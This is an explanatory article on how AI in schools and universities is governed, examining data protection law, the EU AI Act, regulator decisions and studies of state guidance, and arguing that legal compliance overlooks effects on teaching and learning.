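# The focus on legal compliance in the governance of AI in education, and the social and pedagogical effects it leaves out

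## AI in schools and universities, and what it means to govern it

Artificial intelligence in education is the use of AI systems for teaching, assessment, prediction, monitoring or administration in schools, colleges and universities. Researchers built computer-based instruction in the 1960s and added AI techniques in the 1970s to produce intelligent tutoring systems, which estimate what a learner knows and choose the next exercise to match. AI use in education spread much faster after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In the United States, 85 percent of teachers used AI during the 2024–25 school year, according to a Center for Democracy & Technology survey reported in GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026). Only about half of them got any training or information about it from their school.

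### What schools and universities use AI for

Tutoring chatbots such as Khanmigo, which the American nonprofit Khan Academy built on a general-purpose language model, answer pupils' questions and comment on their attempts. Automated grading is older. The Educational Testing Service, which runs the TOEFL test of English, has for years scored essays with a program called e-rater alongside human raters. AI-writing detectors estimate how much of a text a machine produced, and Turnitin, whose plagiarism checker many universities already had, added one in 2023. Exam-monitoring software such as Proctorio records students through their webcams while they sit an exam at home and flags behaviour it classes as suspicious. *What is Ethical* (2025), a conceptual paper on AI in higher education, draws on earlier studies to list Proctorio among tools whose surveillance has led to racial bias and a loss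 of trust in marginalised communities.

Some AI tools are for teachers, such as TeachFX, an American product that records lessons and gives teachers feedback on them. School offices also have AI tools. Bromcom and Arbor, two leading suppliers of school record systems in the UK, use AI to analyse trends in attendance and student performance.

Dropout prediction turns records of student behaviour into a risk score. *Beyond Compliance* (Varadaraju and Vijayakumar, 2026) describes a hypothetical example of a typical university system. Each week, the system combines data from the online course platform, the attendance record and the gradebook to give each student in certain first-year courses a score from 0 to 100. The score is based on four warning signs: seven days without a login, two missing assignments, attendance below 75 percent and a course average below 70 percent. A student who scores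 60 or more appears on an adviser's dashboard, and the adviser should write to that student within 48 hours. Such systems are a form of learning analytics, the collection and analysis of data about students to understand or steer their learning.

A lot of AI reaches classrooms without anyone at the school choosing it. In *A learning curve?*, a review of UK schools for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Nuffield Foundation, Samson and Pothong (2025) found that AI use was mostly informal, with teachers and pupils using general products such as ChatGPT, and found very few AI tools made for education. The balance has since shifted, as suppliers of edtech, the digital products that companies sell or give to schools, colleges and universities, have been adding AI to software that schools already run. In August 2026 Google added its Gemini model to Google Classroom for some schools.

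### Who makes the rules

A governance framework is any set of laws, standards, guidance or local policies that determines which AI systems schools and universities may use, and how. No single body writes it. Legislators pass statutes, such as the European Union's AI Act, and also hold inquiries. The Education Committee of the British House of Commons is conducting one, *The use of Artificial Intelligence and EdTech in Education*, which took written evidence until April 2026. Its terms extend well beyond data protection (the law on collecting, using, sharing and keeping information about identifiable people) to children's digital rights, safeguarding, inequalities and assessment.

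In 2021 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, investigated facial recognition in nine schools in North Ayrshire, Scotland. As Samson and Pothong recount, it found that all nine had broken data protection law, partly because they had not explained clearly enough to pupils how their data was collected and used.

Education ministries advise schools on technology, buy it and sometimes evaluate it. From 1998 a British agency, Becta, helped schools to procure technology and studied its effects in classrooms. The government closed Becta in 2011, and Samson and Pothong found that no other body had taken over evaluating the use and impact of technology in schools. England's Department for Education has since taken on some of this work. According to a departmental statement on Parallel Parliament's *Education* page, the department announced in January 2026 that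 it was updating its safety standards for generative AI products, and it is running edtech testbeds and trials of AI tutoring to measure effects on attainment.

School districts can act more bluntly. On 2 September 2026, eight days before the start of term, New York City announced that it would ban student-facing generative AI from preschool through eighth grade (to about age 14) and allow limited use in high school. Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026) reports that officials were disabling AI features in 38 programs already in city schools, did not say which ones, and had little hard data on how much AI the schools were using. The ban depends on a pupil's grade and on whether a tool responds to prompts, so it covers even products that handle data faultlessly.

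Universities write their own policies, mostly about what students may do with generative AI. Lecturers also influence how AI is used when they build teaching tools. *Instructional Governance by Design* (2026), a paper on computing education, argues that how much authority an AI tutor has, and how much thinking it leaves to the learner, should be decided in the design of the tool as well as in institutional policy and course rules.

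Vendors also govern AI in schools, though nobody elected or appointed them to do it. Jiang (2026) reports in *Google's New Rules Hand Schools Hard Choices About AI and Search*, for Education Week, that Google plans to give schools an on/off switch for AI. The plan could affect schools that are trying to restrict AI, because they would be choosing between options that Google has set. Kerssens and van Dijck argue more generally that schools lose some of their independence in deciding how to teach as they come to depend on a global digital infrastructure.

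The rules these bodies make differ in force. Schools must follow binding law, which is backed by penalties or court orders, whereas guidance makes recommendations. American state education departments have issued a lot of guidance. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026), a study of these documents for kindergarten through twelfth grade, notes that they set out rules and official positions but cannot be enforced directly like a statute or regulation. Guidance and law often don't cover the same issues. Eight states discuss the possible harms of AI companions (chatbots that act as a friend or partner) in their guidance, but five of them have passed no law on the subject. Many states that do have AI companion laws for minors don't mention them in their guidance. *K-12 AI Policy Compared* (Kessler, 2026) describes Florida, California, Ohio and Maryland as taking very different approaches.

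Local policy applies only to people in one district, school or university, which enforces it through discipline, employment terms or control of the network. It can constrain those people more than national guidance, as the New York ban does.

### Compliance, and harms that it can miss

Compliance means meeting the requirements of existing law or written rules, and being able to show it. *Trustworthiness of Legal Considerations for the Use of LLMs in Education* (2025) treats compliance as the legal minimum and contrasts it with ethics, which concerns responsible use beyond that minimum.

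Vendors can document compliance with a requirement without meeting it in practice. The EDDS Institute, which audits edtech, examined ten widely used platforms in the UK between September and December 2025 and sent its findings to the Education Committee. Vendors typically demonstrated compliance with documents and policy statements. When auditors tested those statements against the running systems, they often found that controls were incomplete or that no one could provide evidence of them. Several vendors that handle children's data could not produce a completed data protection impact assessment, the written risk analysis that European and UK law requires before high-risk uses of personal data. The institute named no vendors, gave no count for each failing, and wants the kind of independent audits it carries out, so its findings are better read as a warning than as a measure of how common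 the failings are. They still matter wherever governance depends on vendors' paperwork, because schools carry the legal responsibility and have little else to go on.

Some harms remain even when a system complies fully with the law, on paper and in practice. Socio-technical effects arise from a system together with the people, habits and institutions around it, so inspecting the software alone would not reveal them. Suppose again that a university uses an early-alert score, and that the score is accurate, the data were collected lawfully, and errors are equally rare for every group of students. Two advisers each see a student with a score of 72. One writes to ask whether something has happened. The other already believes that students from this student's background struggle, takes the score as proof, and steers the student towards an easier degree. An auditor could check all the code and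 records without finding the fault, because it lies in the second adviser's existing belief. To detect it, someone would have to follow the students and watch how advisers use the dashboard.

The example is invented, but *The Ethics of AI in Education* (Porayska-Pomsta, Holmes and Nemorin, 2024) describes the same mechanism, drawing on earlier work by Holstein and Doroudi. A tool with unbiased data and algorithms can still do harm when it confirms what its users already think. Eynon, who also takes a socio-technical view, traces unfairness from the making of a model to its use in practice.

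Institutional decisions matter in the same way. Varadaraju and Vijayakumar warn that lowering the alert threshold from 60 to 40 could greatly increase the number of students on the dashboard and change the advisers' workload. They give no weights for the four indicators, but if each counted for 25 points, a student would need three indicators to reach 60 and only two to reach 40. Even with the software working as its makers intended, a student who studies offline and commutes a long way could then trigger an alert through missed logins and classes alone, despite having good marks and handing in every assignment.

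### Four areas of ethical concern

In 2021 Holmes and colleagues proposed a draft ethics framework for AI in education covering three areas, which were data, models and education. Porayska-Pomsta, Holmes and Nemorin later split education into pedagogy, meaning how people teach and learn, and the socio-technical context in which teaching takes place. The resulting four areas can be used to assess a law, a guidance document or a school policy.

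Data governance concerns whom the data represent as well as privacy and consent, so data protection is only part of it. The unLOCKE project tested a computerised exercise to help primary school children resist impulsive wrong answers in maths and science. Many schools, mainly rural ones, lacked adequate equipment or reliable internet, which limited what data the researchers could collect, and so whose experience could inform the adaptive parts of the system. This gap would remain even if every family had consented.

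The data an AI system uses may not measure what its designers intend. A designer may treat the time between login and logout as engagement, or a click on a download link as reading. Fairness can also be defined in more than one way. One standard requires a dropout predictor to flag the same share of every group of students, while another requires it to make mistakes at the same rate in every group. When dropout rates differ between groups, no useful predictor can meet both standards, so someone has to choose between them.

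For governance, a pedagogical effect is a change in what or how students learn, or in how teachers teach. Porayska-Pomsta and colleagues argue that their own field has concentrated on drill, practice and exam-style testing, partly because well-defined science subjects are easier to model, and that this leaves little room for exploration, collaboration or learning from failure. A system may also give neurodivergent pupils feedback whose timing and amount suit other children. The researchers want designers to check whether the teaching method fits the educational goal and whether a teacher can change that method.

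The socio-technical context includes the school, the home and the wider system. Poorer students may lack the devices a product requires. Automated marking may save teachers hours, but it may also remove one of their main ways of learning how a student thinks and, over time, weaken their skill in judging work.

The categories overlap. For example, a marking tool that changes how a teacher teaches belongs under both pedagogy and context. Porayska-Pomsta and colleagues also wrote their questions for designers and users of these systems, and a legislature may have good reason to leave some of them to teachers. *AI in Education Beyond Learning Outcomes* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) instead sorts harms by their effect on the student, under cognition, agency, emotion and ethics. It describes a cycle that starts with cognitive offloading, in which learners let a tool do their thinking.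 They make less effort, come to trust the tool too much, and become less independent. This scheme is better for following a harm through a student's life, but it groups privacy, surveillance and academic integrity under ethics, so it is poorly suited to showing whether rule-makers have attended to data at the expense of teaching.

### The charge against current governance

That is what critics allege. Varadaraju and Vijayakumar call the governance of student data "compliance-first" and say that in many institutions the first question about a new system is whether the law permits it. The complaint contains three separate claims:

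1. Governance frameworks for AI in education deal mainly with data.
2. They leave out pedagogy and the socio-technical context.
3. This omission damages trust.

Varadaraju and Vijayakumar support the first two claims by comparing four existing instruments: the American law on student records, the EU's data protection regulation, and two sets of sector guidance on learning analytics. All four cover lawfulness, but only one, a code of practice from the British education technology body Jisc, gets even partial credit for addressing whether a system has an educational purpose that justifies its use of data. The comparison states the claims clearly but is weak evidence for them, because the two researchers awarded the marks themselves and gave full marks only to their own framework.

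Other documents go beyond legal compliance. *TEAS* (2026), a proposal for a technical standard, describes a checklist from the edtech consortium 1EdTech that covers data protection and also tells institutions to redesign their assessments, which is a matter of pedagogy. *TEAS* criticizes the checklist for giving institutions no method to verify vendors' answers to its questions about privacy and bias. School district policies, according to *Education-centered critical policy analysis of AI* (2026), often cover academic integrity, responsible use and teacher guidance as well as privacy.

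University policies also complicate the claim about data. *Navigating the Ethical and Societal Impacts of Generative AI* (2025) found that plagiarism, academic integrity and copyright dominate the compliance-focused policies, because universities could extend their existing rules on these subjects. Such policies govern students' conduct more than the behaviour of AI systems, and they do not fit neatly into any of the four areas. The same analysis found that university policies frequently mention cognitive offloading, so whether they leave out pedagogical effects depends largely on what counts as leaving them out. A policy that warns of offloading in one sentence but requires nothing of anyone hardly governs pedagogy.

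The claim about trust is the hardest to establish. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (2026) argues that trustworthiness comes from relationships among designers, institutions and the people a system affects, so governing through tools and procedures risks shifting moral responsibility into "artefacts of compliance". This is a theory of how institutions come to deserve trust, not of whether people trust them. Few parents or students ever read a governance framework, and they may lose faith in a system because it leaked their data or graded them unfairly, whatever the rules covered. The claim needs evidence that people withdraw trust because of effects on teaching, relationships or fairness that compliance left unexamined, and it could be false even if the other two are true.

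## What the law requires before a school uses an AI system

One example is a maths chatbot for 12-year-olds that a company has built on a general-purpose language model and sells to schools. Pupils sign in with their school accounts and type a problem or their own working. The chatbot replies with a hint, but never a final answer or a grade. The company stores the conversations for a year, and teachers can read them.

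State schools in Ireland, England and Ohio that want to buy a maths chatbot face different laws. The Irish school has to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and with the EU AI Act. The English school has to comply with the UK's version of the GDPR. In Ohio the main federal laws are FERPA, which covers student records, and COPPA, which covers children's data online. These laws impose real duties, but a conscientious lawyer could approve the purchase in all three places without finding out whether the chatbot helps anyone learn maths.

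### Data protection law in the EU and the UK

The GDPR has applied since May 2018, and the UK kept it as domestic law after leaving the EU. It covers nearly anything an organisation does with information about an identifiable person. The chatbot falls under it because the sign-in links every conversation to a named child.

Under the law, the school is the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and the company is its processor, which handles the data on the school's instructions. In Scotland the local authority would be the controller, according to the Scottish Government's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in schools*. The school and the company must sign a contract that holds the company to those instructions. If the company also wants to use the conversations to improve its own products, it becomes a controller for that purpose. The school then needs a legal justification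 for handing the data over, and the company needs one for using them.

The GDPR calls such a justification a lawful basis and lists six, including consent, legal obligation and the performance of a public task. Both schools would rely on public task, because teaching maths is a state school's job. The Department for Education's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (DUAA)* checklist tells English schools that this will usually remain the right choice for their statutory functions, even though the 2025 Act created a new basis for purposes such as safeguarding and crime prevention. Parents can object to the processing, but the school does not need their permission. The processing must be necessary for the task, which regulators take to mean a targeted and proportionate way of reaching the aim. A school can usually argue that its use meets this test without evidence of results.

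Extra conditions apply to sensitive data. If the chatbot adjusted its hints to a pupil's recorded dyslexia, it would be using health data, and the school would need a further legal ground.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, such as an automatic rejection from a course. The UK loosened this rule in the 2025 Act. The Department for Education explains that schools may make wider use of automated decisions if they tell people about them, let them challenge the outcome and offer a human review. The chatbot chooses which hint to give hundreds of times a day, but no single hint matters much, so the restriction does not apply under either version of the rule. A year of hints might still change how a child approaches a problem, but Article 22 covers each decision separately and so misses effects that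 build up slowly.

The check that comes closest to a general review is the DPIA. Article 35 of the GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), requires one before any processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people's "rights and freedoms", particularly where the processing involves new technologies. The assessment must describe the processing and its purposes, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and set out measures against them. The UK regulator breaks the work into seven steps in the ICO's *How do we do a DPIA?*, which the English school could follow like this:

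1. **Identify the need.** The users are children and the technology is new to the school, so the school decides to do an assessment.
2. **Describe the processing.** It records what pupils type, where the company stores it, who can read it and for how long.
3. **Consider consultation.** It asks parents and pupils for their views, or writes down why it did not.
4. **Assess necessity and proportionality.** It names public task as its lawful basis and considers whether pupils could use pseudonyms.
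5. **Identify and assess risks.** A child might type something about trouble at home, or the company might leak the conversations.
6. **Identify measures.** The school cuts storage from a year to 30 days, and the contract forbids the company to train models on the conversations.
7. **Sign off and record the outcome.** The data protection officer's advice goes on file, and the school reviews the assessment from time to time.

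If the school cannot reduce a high risk, it must consult the regulator before it starts using the system, according to the ICO's *Data protection impact assessments*. The chatbot would be unlikely to need this consultation. The school could also complete all seven steps of the assessment honestly without considering how the chatbot affects pupils' learning of algebra.

The University of Roehampton's *DPIA template*, a form of the kind that many institutions use, includes questions about the intended effect on individuals and the wider benefits. A maths teacher could write there that a chatbot should make pupils more confident with equations, but neither question requires evidence that this hope is reasonable or a later check on whether it came true.

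English guidance on generative AI has the same emphasis. The Department for Education's *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) and data protection in schools* advises schools to consult their data protection officer, use only approved tools, understand how a tool uses personal data and check its output for accuracy. In its worked example, an administrator who needs to email a parent about a child's behaviour asks a free AI tool to draft the message from her notes, leaving out the pupil's name and class and adding them afterwards. This keeps the data safe, but the example does not address whether a family should get a machine-drafted email about their child's behaviour, which is a question about the relationship between school and home. However, the page is one chapter of a data protection manual, and it refers schools to the department's product safety standards, which cover more.

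The bigger limitation is that all these duties depend on personal data. If the company removes the sign-in and stores nothing, the GDPR mostly stops applying, except to whatever a pupil types about herself. The hints stay the same, as does any effect they have on learning.

### Federal law in the United States

FERPA, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974, applies to schools that receive money from the US Department of Education. It gives parents the right to see their child's education records, to ask for corrections and, with some exceptions, to decide whether the school may disclose them. One exception, for "school officials", allows the Ohio school to share pupils' records with the chatbot company without asking parents. A contractor can count as a school official if it does work the school would otherwise give its own staff, the school keeps direct control over how the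 contractor uses the records, and the contractor does not pass them on without authority.

FERPA does not require anything like a DPIA, so the Ohio school does not have to document any risks before it switches the chatbot on. Parents who believe a school has broken the law can complain to the department, which can ultimately withhold funds. The Supreme Court ruled in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* in 2002 that they cannot sue under the statute.

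COPPA, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, binds companies rather than schools. A commercial online service aimed at children under 13 must get verifiable consent from a parent before it collects their personal information. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law, has long let schools consent on parents' behalf when the company uses the data only for the school's educational purposes. The chatbot company would rely on this policy. In 2023 the FTC accused Edmodo, a classroom platform, of using pupils' data for advertising and leaving schools to do its compliance work. Edmodo agreed to a $6 million penalty, which the FTC suspended because the company could not pay. COPPA covers only children under 13, so pupils in a class of 12-year-olds would lose its protection as they turned 13 during the school year.

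The FTC amended its COPPA rule in 2025 and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. A company now needs separate parental consent to disclose children's information to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service, and the FTC stated that training AI models does not count as integral. Companies must also have a written security programme and a written retention policy. They may not keep children's data indefinitely, so a chatbot company could not store children's conversations for years in case they became useful.

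The FTC left out two of its proposals that would have dealt more directly with what happens in classrooms. The first would have restricted companies from using children's data to send notifications that encourage children to stay on a service. This was the nearest either federal law came to regulating dependence on a product. The second would have written school consent into the rule, with conditions for edtech companies. The FTC put it off because the Department of Education planned to change the FERPA regulations.

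States add their own laws, which also concern data. California's 2014 student privacy statute, for example, bars edtech companies from selling pupils' information or using it for targeted advertising. *Trustworthiness of Legal Considerations for the Use of LLMs in Education* identifies data protection law as the common foundation for AI in education in nearly all the countries it compares, and calls it debatable whether the GDPR and FERPA are sufficient for problems specific to AI. The laws covered so far therefore support the first part of the critics' charge, that governance deals mainly with data.

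### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems as products. Its duties depend mainly on what a system is for, whether or not the system handles personal data. Its definitions, set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), distinguish a provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name, from a deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. The chatbot company is a provider and the Irish school is a deployer.

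The heaviest duties fall on high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists four uses of AI in education that count as high-risk:

- deciding on access or admission to an institution or programme, or assigning people to one;
- evaluating learning outcomes;
- assessing the level of education that someone should receive or will be able to access;
- monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests.

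The list exists because these systems can shape the course of a person's education and career. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) also mention the right to education and the danger of repeating historical discrimination against groups including women, disabled people and ethnic minorities. These concerns are not about privacy, so the AI Act is a substantial exception to the claim that governance deals mainly with data.

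The maths chatbot, however, does not benefit from these rules. The European Commission separates summative evaluation, which leads to a grade or qualification, from formative evaluation, which helps students improve as they learn. Only systems that contribute to summative evaluation fall under the second use on the list. The draft guidelines exclude tutoring systems that give personalised feedback, adaptive software that adjusts the difficulty of exercises, and learning analytics platforms that track engagement and report to teachers. The last exclusion also seems to cover an early-alert dashboard for advisers, as long as nobody uses the scores to place students on particular courses.

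How the school uses the chatbot can change whether it counts as high-risk. One of the Commission's examples is a learning assistant that writes a report on each pupil at the end of a unit. The assistant is meant to give feedback, but it is high-risk if the teacher uses the reports when deciding grades. The Irish teachers' chatbot could likewise become high-risk if they began to consult its logs before settling end-of-year marks, or if it began recommending which pupils should move to a higher maths class. A school that changes a system's purpose in this way can take on the legal duties of a provider, which few schools could carry out.

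The Commission's exclusion of adaptive systems is open to challenge. In the Act's text, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the second use covers evaluating learning outcomes "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process". The Commission's draft omits those words from its list of the four uses, then excludes adaptive systems, which exist to steer learning. A chatbot that works out from a child's attempt what she has misunderstood, and picks the next hint accordingly, fits the Act's wording rather well. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) acknowledge that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. The education clause was already causing confusion in 2025. The AI Accountability Lab's *AIAL Feedback to European Commission's AI Act High-Risk Targeted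 Consultation* (2025) concentrated on it and listed undefined terms and contradictions, including in how the Act fits with the GDPR.

If a court did find the chatbot high-risk, the company would have to manage risks, test its data for bias, keep technical documentation, design the product so that people can oversee it, and meet accuracy standards. These duties are demanding, but they do not obviously include showing that pupils learn. In the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act, the EU's legislators described the dangers they had in mind as bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency. A chatbot could leave children worse at algebra without having any of these problems.

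The Irish school would also have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). Article 27 requires one from public bodies, and from private organisations that provide public services, before they first use most kinds of high-risk system. The school would describe how it plans to use the chatbot, for how long and how often, and which groups of people it will affect. It would set out the specific risks of harm to those groups, how humans will oversee the system, and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It would send the results to the national supervisory authority. If a DPIA already covers some of this, the FRIA adds to it.

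A FRIA can address learning more fully than a DPIA because it assesses the use of the system rather than the use of data, and because EU fundamental rights law includes a right to education and a duty to treat the child's best interests as a primary consideration. But on the Commission's reading the chatbot is not high-risk, so the Irish school does not have to do a FRIA. Exam proctoring software does require one, even though a pupil may use it for only a few hours a year and the chatbot could be part of every maths lesson.

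#### What applies now, and what has to wait

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Regulation 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July and postponed them, along with the FRIA, to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include education. The stated reasons were that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission had wanted the date to depend on when the standards were ready, but the Parliament and the Council insisted on a fixed one.

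A company that lawfully sells a high-risk product before December 2027 can keep selling the same version without meeting the new requirements until it makes a significant change to the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. An exam-monitoring product first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale to private schools for years under the old rules.

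Some parts of the Act already apply to the chatbot. Since February 2025 it has been illegal to use AI to infer people's emotions in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition as based on biometric data, such as faces or voices, and the Commission reads the ban in the same way. The company therefore could not add a voice mode that detects frustration in a child's tone. The ban would not stop the chatbot from concluding from the typed words "I'm so stupid" that a pupil is upset and changing its manner to keep her working, though a teacher might see little difference between the two.

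Another ban covers AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, including their age, in ways that distort their behaviour and are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It might apply to a companion chatbot that used a child's loneliness to keep her talking for hours, but it would be very hard to apply to an AI tutor that leaves a class slightly too reliant on hints.

The chatbot must also tell pupils that it is an AI, unless that is obvious. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) confirms that this duty took effect on 2 August 2026 as planned. The school must support AI literacy among its staff, a duty that the amending law weakened. Providers and deployers used to have to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, as far as they could. Under the new text, they must take measures to support its development but need not guarantee any particular level for anyone. The duty covers teachers,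 because they operate AI on the school's behalf, but the Act does not require anyone to teach the 12-year-olds how to use a hint well.

The AI Act regulates how schools sort and watch students much more than how they teach them. It places few duties on systems used only for teaching. That choice is defensible. A pupil can recover from a bad hint by the next lesson, whereas a wrong admissions decision may affect them for years, and full documentation for every spelling app would be expensive. But the choice assumes that small effects on learning stay small, and legislators did not have to show that they do.

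### The questions nobody had to answer

Suppose that the schools and the company have now done everything the law requires of them. None of them had to answer questions like these:

- After a term with the chatbot, do pupils do better on a test without it than similar pupils who had only a textbook and a teacher?
- Do pupils try a problem before they ask for a hint, and does that change between September and June?
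- Do children who are already behind benefit as much as confident ones, or do they keep asking until the hints add up to an answer?
- Does the chatbot explain equations in the way the class has learned, or does it introduce a second method that confuses people?
- What does the teacher stop noticing when pupils make their mistakes in a chat window instead of an exercise book?
- Which activity does the chatbot replace: homework alone, help from a parent, or working through a problem with a friend?
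- What result would make the school stop using it?

Many schools will ask some of these questions anyway, because they don't generally buy things they believe to be useless. A maths teacher who tries the chatbot for ten minutes will probably notice that it uses the wrong method. Slow effects are harder for teachers to see. A pupil who relies heavily on hints may hand in excellent homework all year, and her teacher has no obvious reason to investigate until the exam.

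The law may partly cover one question on the list, whether weaker pupils benefit less. This is partly a question of fairness, and a school could reasonably include it among the discrimination risks in a DPIA if the weaker pupils were disproportionately disabled or from an ethnic minority. However, discrimination law does not protect pupils simply for being behind in maths.

### How far "rights and freedoms" can reach

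Defenders of data protection can reasonably reply that Article 35 refers to risks to people's rights and freedoms, which include more than privacy. European data protection authorities read this as mainly concerning privacy and data protection, but accept that it can extend to other fundamental rights, such as freedom of thought and freedom from discrimination. The right to education is also a fundamental right. On this view, a school that suspects its chatbot is weakening pupils' learning already has a legal reason to record that risk and act on it, and the fault lies with schools and consultants who fill in the form too narrowly.

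The regulator, the ICO, tells organisations to weigh both the likelihood and the severity of harm, and treats a high probability of some harm as potentially high risk even if the harm is not serious. A small loss of fluency in algebra across most of a year group could therefore count as potentially high risk. A parent might also argue that a chatbot that does not help pupils learn fails the test of necessity, because it cannot be necessary for the task of teaching them.

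Regulators have applied the law in this broader spirit in two cases about schools. In 2018 an upper secondary school in Skellefteå, in northern Sweden, spent three weeks testing facial recognition to register the attendance of 22 students, who had agreed to take part. In August 2019 the Swedish data protection authority fined the municipality 200,000 kronor (about 19,000 euros), Sweden's first fine under the GDPR.

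The authority held that the students' consent was invalid because they depend on the school, for their grades among other things, and so cannot freely refuse what it asks. It also found that cameras intruded excessively into students' everyday environment when the school could take attendance in simpler ways. The municipality had not done an adequate DPIA or consulted the authority beforehand. The decision went well beyond data security to address the school's power over its students, which is the kind of socio-technical effect that critics accuse compliance of ignoring.

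That reasoning has less force against the chatbot. Faces used for identification are biometric data, which the GDPR allows organisations to use only in narrow circumstances, and the municipality needed the students' consent because it had no other adequate ground. The two European schools buying the chatbot rely on public task, so it doesn't matter that the imbalance of power would make consent invalid. A regulator could still ask whether a school has a less intrusive way to teach algebra, but typed maths problems are not very intrusive. The British investigation in North Ayrshire also concerned facial recognition, and regulators have found it easier to act against that technology than against software that talks to children.

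The Danish case, which concerns a far more ordinary product, began with a parent's complaint about a Google account that a school in Helsingør had set up for his child. In July 2022 the Danish data protection authority banned the municipality from using Google's Chromebook laptops and Workspace software in its schools, because it had not properly assessed the risks to pupils. The authority suspended the ban in September so that the municipality could put its documentation in order. In January 2024 it issued a wider order to 53 municipalities. It found that they had a legal basis for giving pupils' data to Google for teaching, but not for letting Google use the data to develop its own products.

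In this case, data protection law worked on behalf of schoolchildren against a very large company. A municipality that let the chatbot's maker use pupils' conversations to improve its model would face the same objection. The case also bears on Kerssens and van Dijck's worry that schools are losing their independence to global suppliers. The authority objected that the municipalities had introduced the technology before looking into its data flows.

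It offered more limited remedies. The municipalities could stop passing the data on, Google could stop using them for its own purposes, or the Danish parliament could pass a law allowing the transfer. The municipalities changed their arrangements with Google, and the laptops stayed in classrooms. Nobody had to show that children learned better with the laptops than without them, or that teachers could still do their job if they chose another supplier. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, for 31 days according to *Trustworthiness of Legal Considerations for the Use of LLMs in Education*. One of its objections was that OpenAI did not check users' ages and so exposed children to unsuitable answers. This objection concerned content rather than confidentiality, but the service returned once OpenAI had added age checks and clearer information.

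In each of these cases, the regulator could act because of how data was handled, whether the problem was a face scan, a transfer to Google or a missing age check. Once the institution or company fixed the problem or stopped the practice, the regulator had no further grounds to act. A maths chatbot with a proper contract, short storage times and no biometric features gives a regulator few grounds to act, even if the children using it are slowly forgetting how to start a problem on their own.

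## Counts of what AI policies and guidance for education cover

Teachers and students seldom deal with the GDPR or the AI Act directly. They get their rules from education ministry or state department guidance, a district policy or a university web page. Institutions have published enough of these documents since 2022 for researchers to count the topics they cover. Researchers usually do this through content analysis, in which they define a list of topics, called a codebook, and mark which ones appear in each document. Two people often mark the documents separately to check how far their judgments agree.

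Counting what policies cover is the most direct test of the claim that governance deals mainly with data, but the results depend on how a researcher defines covering a topic. A policy can mention a topic, give it a lot of space, or oblige someone to act on it. Suppose one sentence of a school district's 20-page AI policy tells staff to comply with FERPA, and 12 pages suggest ways to use AI in lessons. Someone who counts mentions would score privacy and teaching equally, and someone who counts pages would conclude that the district cares mostly about teaching. Neither count would show that teachers must follow the FERPA sentence but can ignore the suggestions.

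### Guidance from American states

By May 2026, 36 education departments, including Puerto Rico's, had issued guidance on AI, according to Education Week (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank on data policy, had earlier reviewed the guidance of 25 states. Its review, Student Privacy Compass' *State Guidance on the Use of Generative AI in K-12 Education*, found that all 25 mention data privacy or provide resources that do. About 20 refer to laws such as FERPA and COPPA, about 21 mention data security, and about 12 tell people to keep personal information out of AI systems. Only about three stress reviewing policies and agreements regularly.

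The forum called most of this material superficial, and the passages it collected in Student Privacy Compass' *State Guidance on AI Use in K-12 Schools* (2025) vary considerably. Under Kentucky's guidance, all use of AI should follow federal and state privacy laws. Alabama's guidance is a template for districts, with contract wording in which the supplier promises not to train new products on the data it receives. Both states are counted the same way, as mentioning privacy. Because the forum looked only for privacy, its review cannot show whether states pay more attention to privacy than to teaching.

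*U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* covers 36 documents, totaling 1,539 pages, and applies the same 28 yes-or-no questions to each. Two researchers coded every document separately and agreed on 86.3 percent of the answers. Their kappa, which adjusts for agreement expected by chance, was 0.73, which is conventionally considered substantial. The team then had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5, check the coding. It flagged 145 answers, and the team agreed with it on 60.

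Privacy, academic integrity and algorithmic bias each appear in 35 of the 36 documents, and the exception each time is a three-page document from New Jersey. Teacher training appears in 92 percent of the documents, personalised learning in 86 percent and the redesign of assessment in 75 percent. Measured by mentions, the states' documents do not deal mainly with data or leave out pedagogy.

That result is weaker than it looks, because a yes-or-no answer ignores depth, as the researchers acknowledge. Hawaii's two-page document and Illinois's 408-page one both count as a yes for redesigning assessment. Many of the passages on personalised learning are a single sentence, such as Kentucky's hope that AI will support lessons "catering to individual student needs", with no example of a product that does so. The 35 positive answers are also not 35 separate decisions about what matters, because the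 documents share sources and wording. Twenty-eight of the 36 documents cite TeachAI, a coalition that publishes a toolkit for people writing AI guidance. Wyoming used TeachAI's template word for word, and the researchers found 88 nearly identical sentences shared across the documents.

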